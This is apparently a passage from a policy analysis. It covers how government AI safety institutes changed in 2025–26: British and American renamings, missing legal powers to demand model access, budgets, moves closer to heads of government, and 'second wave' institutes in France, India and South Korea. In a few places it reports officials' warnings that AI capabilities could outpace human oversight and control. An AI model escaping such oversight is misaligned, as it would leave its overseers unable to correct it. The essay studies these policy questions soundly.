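The remedies that Araujo and colleagues proposed, greater transparency and a purely technical role, would not have helped, because they are meant to manage an institute's relations with companies. The dependence is limited, however, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can keep British testers from studying it. The UK institute is vulnerable mainly in its work on closed American models, which are also the most capable.

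### A legal right of access

British ministers had promised the institute a legal basis long before the dispute. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes a plan to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. But the plan aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it may not have included a power to demand models. In November 2026 the institute still had no such power.

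The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this as one of ten gaps in British AI policy. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. A right of access would also weaken the incentive for capture, since the institute's staff could publish a critical result without risking their access to the next model. It would not let anyone stop a dangerous release, and the committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap.

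In a BBC interview on December 6, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. He also argued that British law could have only a limited effect while the US and China dominated frontier AI. The committee, which wants legislation, agrees that most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

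The effect of a British testing law would therefore depend largely on how much developers want British customers. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, and a company with no strong reason to refuse would probably accept. In September 2026, though, a company could have faced a British legal demand and a White House request at the same time. It might well have postponed its British launch, leaving British users without the model and the institute with nothing to test. Postponing a launch can lose a company more revenue in a larger market. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the EU's economy is several times the size of Britain's. An international agreement would have a similar advantage. The British government was preparing to call for international regulation when the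 White House backed down, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

People who want legislation disagree about what the institute should become. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn it into a regulator that could enforce safety standards for frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier safety but would keep the institute as an independent technical body, because regulating would threaten its reputation for impartiality. Araujo and colleagues take a similar position. Under such a law, another agency could demand a model and hand it to the institute for testing. That seems the better design, as long as the agency knows enough about AI to recognize when to use its power.

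In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This can be reconciled with Reynolds's position, since ministers could have models tested when they see a need without requiring tests for every frontier model. The power would still be hard to enforce against a company with no staff, assets or customers in Britain.

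## How the institutes' names, mandates and places in government changed

Araujo and colleagues guessed that France might use its February 2025 summit to begin a "second wave" of institutes that would pursue innovation or AI's benefits alongside safety. They thought this model could appeal to more countries than the first one had, particularly developing countries. They gave the example of India, where people working on AI policy took safety seriously but thought mostly about health, education and agriculture. They did not analyze a second wave further because, as of August 2024, they had too little information.

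The guess is hard to test as it stands, since almost every government wants innovation from AI. Britain's taskforce of April 2023 had already combined growth with safety before ministers separated the two. A stricter standard is whether an institute itself has the job of promoting AI as well as testing it. The US center, a first-wave body, is one of the clearest cases.

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

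On February 14, 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change".

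Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle argued that the public expected this kind of focus from such a body, and that other programs in the department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI systems. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. Kyle ended the letter by raising the possibility that AI models could themselves become dangerous without any malicious user. "Security" therefore still included loss of control, although the examples in the press release were all about criminals and weapons.

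*AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) quotes Michael Birtwhistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. Birtwhistle said the government had earlier promised to deal with a wider range of harms through the institute, and that it was unclear who would do so now.

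The AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried more about the British institute's new partners. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf took the partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Khlaaf warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could then clear models that were not ready, and wanted evaluations kept apart from partnerships with industry. The government's press release gave some reason for concern about industry ties, because it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate unit ran that partnership, but ministers now had an economic reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models their institute tested.

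UK AISI's later research mostly supports Kyle's claim of continuity. Its December 2025 study of political persuasion found that models trained to be persuasive became up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate. Another study that month found that nearly a tenth of people in the UK used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. In June 2026 the institute released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in text and speech and in five languages. None of this work is narrowly about crime or national defense. Loss of control also stayed on the agenda. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) pointed to the institute's research on it.

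The critics were right about bias, since the government itself said the same thing. Bias seems to have been a small part of the institute's published work before 2025, so the renaming probably ruled out future research more than it ended existing work. That is still a loss for anyone who had hoped the institute would do more on the subject.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government's July 22 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The government's web page for the institute confirms the move. An outdated footer on the institute's own website still named the old department at the end of November.

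Responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector adoption of AI moved to the Cabinet Office at the same time, alongside a new AI Taskforce meant to find opportunities for growth. The institute's stated mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It still has no duty to promote the technology, so the move does not make it a second-wave institute. But if a model does badly in the institute's tests, the result could now embarrass the same department that wants civil servants to use that model.

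The institute already had a close link to the prime minister through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026. Leung then gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists Leung's new roles as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Members of Parliament found the institute harder to reach. On September 7, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

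Ministers were using the institute's findings in public well before the move. In April 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026) cited the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos and warned business leaders that new models could do hacking work that once required rare expertise.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated November 29, set out the two directors' view of where AI development was heading. The prime minister's office published all four pages the next day, and Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee that afternoon. Byrne (2026) posted the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

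De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. They concluded that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain about this too. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The article attributes to the letter a statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the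 transcript those are Burnham's own words.

The letter is expert advice, and the passages Burnham read out contain no new test results. It arrived a day before the hearing, and Burnham had been discussing the subject with AI companies and other leaders for some time, so it probably put advice the prime minister had already heard into a form he could publish. Burnham used it to introduce four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts who might work inside the companies, and an effort to get the most benefit from AI. The institute did not have this kind of public influence on a prime minister's foreign policy when it was mainly known for testing models.

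### The US center gets two new names

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The Commerce Department made the center the industry's main government contact for testing and asked it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also asked it to look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems and to help protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad.

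This went further than the British change. Kyle had narrowed the list of harms that the UK institute studied, whereas Lutnick also gave the US center the job of defending an industry's interests. The center took on this job while continuing to test models, including Chinese ones.

The center's second renaming came as the federal government was changing its term for AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. A day later, NIST, the center's parent agency, edited its general page about AI, which is now called *Super intelligence*. By October 12, news reports were using the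 center's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The timing strongly suggests that the order led to the new name. The name does not mean that the center now tests only superintelligent systems.

The US center's budget has hardly changed since 2024–25, and Congress again provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts this at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million a year.

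The center also had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. As recently as late July, it had put its name to the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute. Officials can still use test results that aren't published, but outside researchers can't check the methods behind them, and the public can't tell whether the government acts on the warnings.

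### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

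The Associated Press story, from November 8, describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

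Both outcomes are possible at once, since a center with the president's attention may get more money and less freedom to publish. The British institute also moved closer to its head of government in 2026, but ministers announced the move and the institute kept publishing test results. The American arrangement is worse in this respect because it is informal. If a report never appears, Congress cannot easily find out who stopped it. Cairncross's involvement is a further problem because the cyber director's office asked American companies in September to keep new models from the UK institute. The same office would then be helping to manage the American testers and deciding when their closest foreign partner could begin work.

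The center has a role in the administration's framework under Executive Order 14409 for testing frontier models before deployment. The framework is voluntary, so the center needs companies to cooperate. In September, Trump also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

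### A proposed law for the center

The Biden administration created the center and the Trump administration renamed it, both without an act of Congress, and a later administration could presumably abolish it the same way. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the center a basis in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. It still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

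Obernolte thought the $20 million in the bill was "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because no one yet knew the right figure. His proposal would have given the center slightly more money than its British counterpart, while $20 million would give it about a quarter of the British budget. The bill would also only authorize the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately each year. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. That limit could matter as much as the budget, because the work depends on a few people who understand frontier models.

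Obernolte was also preparing a broader bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would give the center legal status, set rules on frontier safety and override many state AI laws. The narrow bill seems more likely to secure the center's legal status, because everyone on the committee supported it and overriding state laws is far more controversial.

If the center were established by law, officials could not abolish it simply by announcing its closure. The law's effect on the center's independence would depend on details such as who appoints the director and whether the center must publish its findings.

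### Japan keeps the word "safety"

Japan's institute kept its name in 2025, when the British and American governments renamed their institutes. In September 2024 it had published two guides, one on what to examine when evaluating an AI system's safety and one on red-teaming methods. The guides fit the "downstream" role that Araujo and colleagues had described.

The first guide from Japan's institute defines safety broadly, with ten aspects that include fairness, privacy and explainability as well as security and misuse. The institute was telling companies to check for unfair treatment a few months before the British government ruled bias out of its own institute's focus. The two institutes still had the same name then, but their ideas of safety already differed considerably. In December 2025, the Japanese cabinet adopted a national AI plan that called for a stronger institute, so the government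 evidently did not see the word "safety" as an obstacle to its AI ambitions.

### Looking for the second wave

Shortly before the February 2025 summit, the French government set up the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA). It brings together existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the two organizations behind the AI Evaluation Center, and has no separate legal identity. The prime minister's defense and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer it. The directorate connects it to industrial policy, but its main tasks are evaluating models, studying risks to national security and supporting regulation. The summit's emphasis on innovation did not carry over into this mandate. INESIA looks more like a first-wave institute with a French administrative structure than the kind of institute Araujo and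 colleagues had imagined.

India fits the guess better. It announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national program that also pays for computing power, datasets and start-ups. The institute is a network in which universities and other partners do much of the research, and its early projects included reducing bias and detecting deepfakes. The mission's main purpose is to develop and spread AI, but the institute itself works mostly on making systems safer, while other parts of the mission do the promotion.

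South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a government research institute for electronics and telecommunications. At the launch, its director presented it as a partner that would reduce the risks holding back Korean AI companies' competitiveness, and stressed that it was not a regulator. An act that took effect in January 2026 gave the institute a legal basis and also supports the country's AI industry. This is close to the combination that Araujo and colleagues had in mind, but South Korea is a rich country with a large technology industry, and it opened the institute before the French summit.

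Australia returned to the original pattern in November 2025, when it announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise on their risks.

Some institutes took on economic aims, but France did not lead them and few developing countries followed. India's government included safety in a program meant to bring AI to more people, while the US government gave an existing safety body the added task of defending companies that already led the world. Araujo and colleagues had expected the new model to attract countries outside the first group, but did not discuss whether a founding member might adopt part of it.
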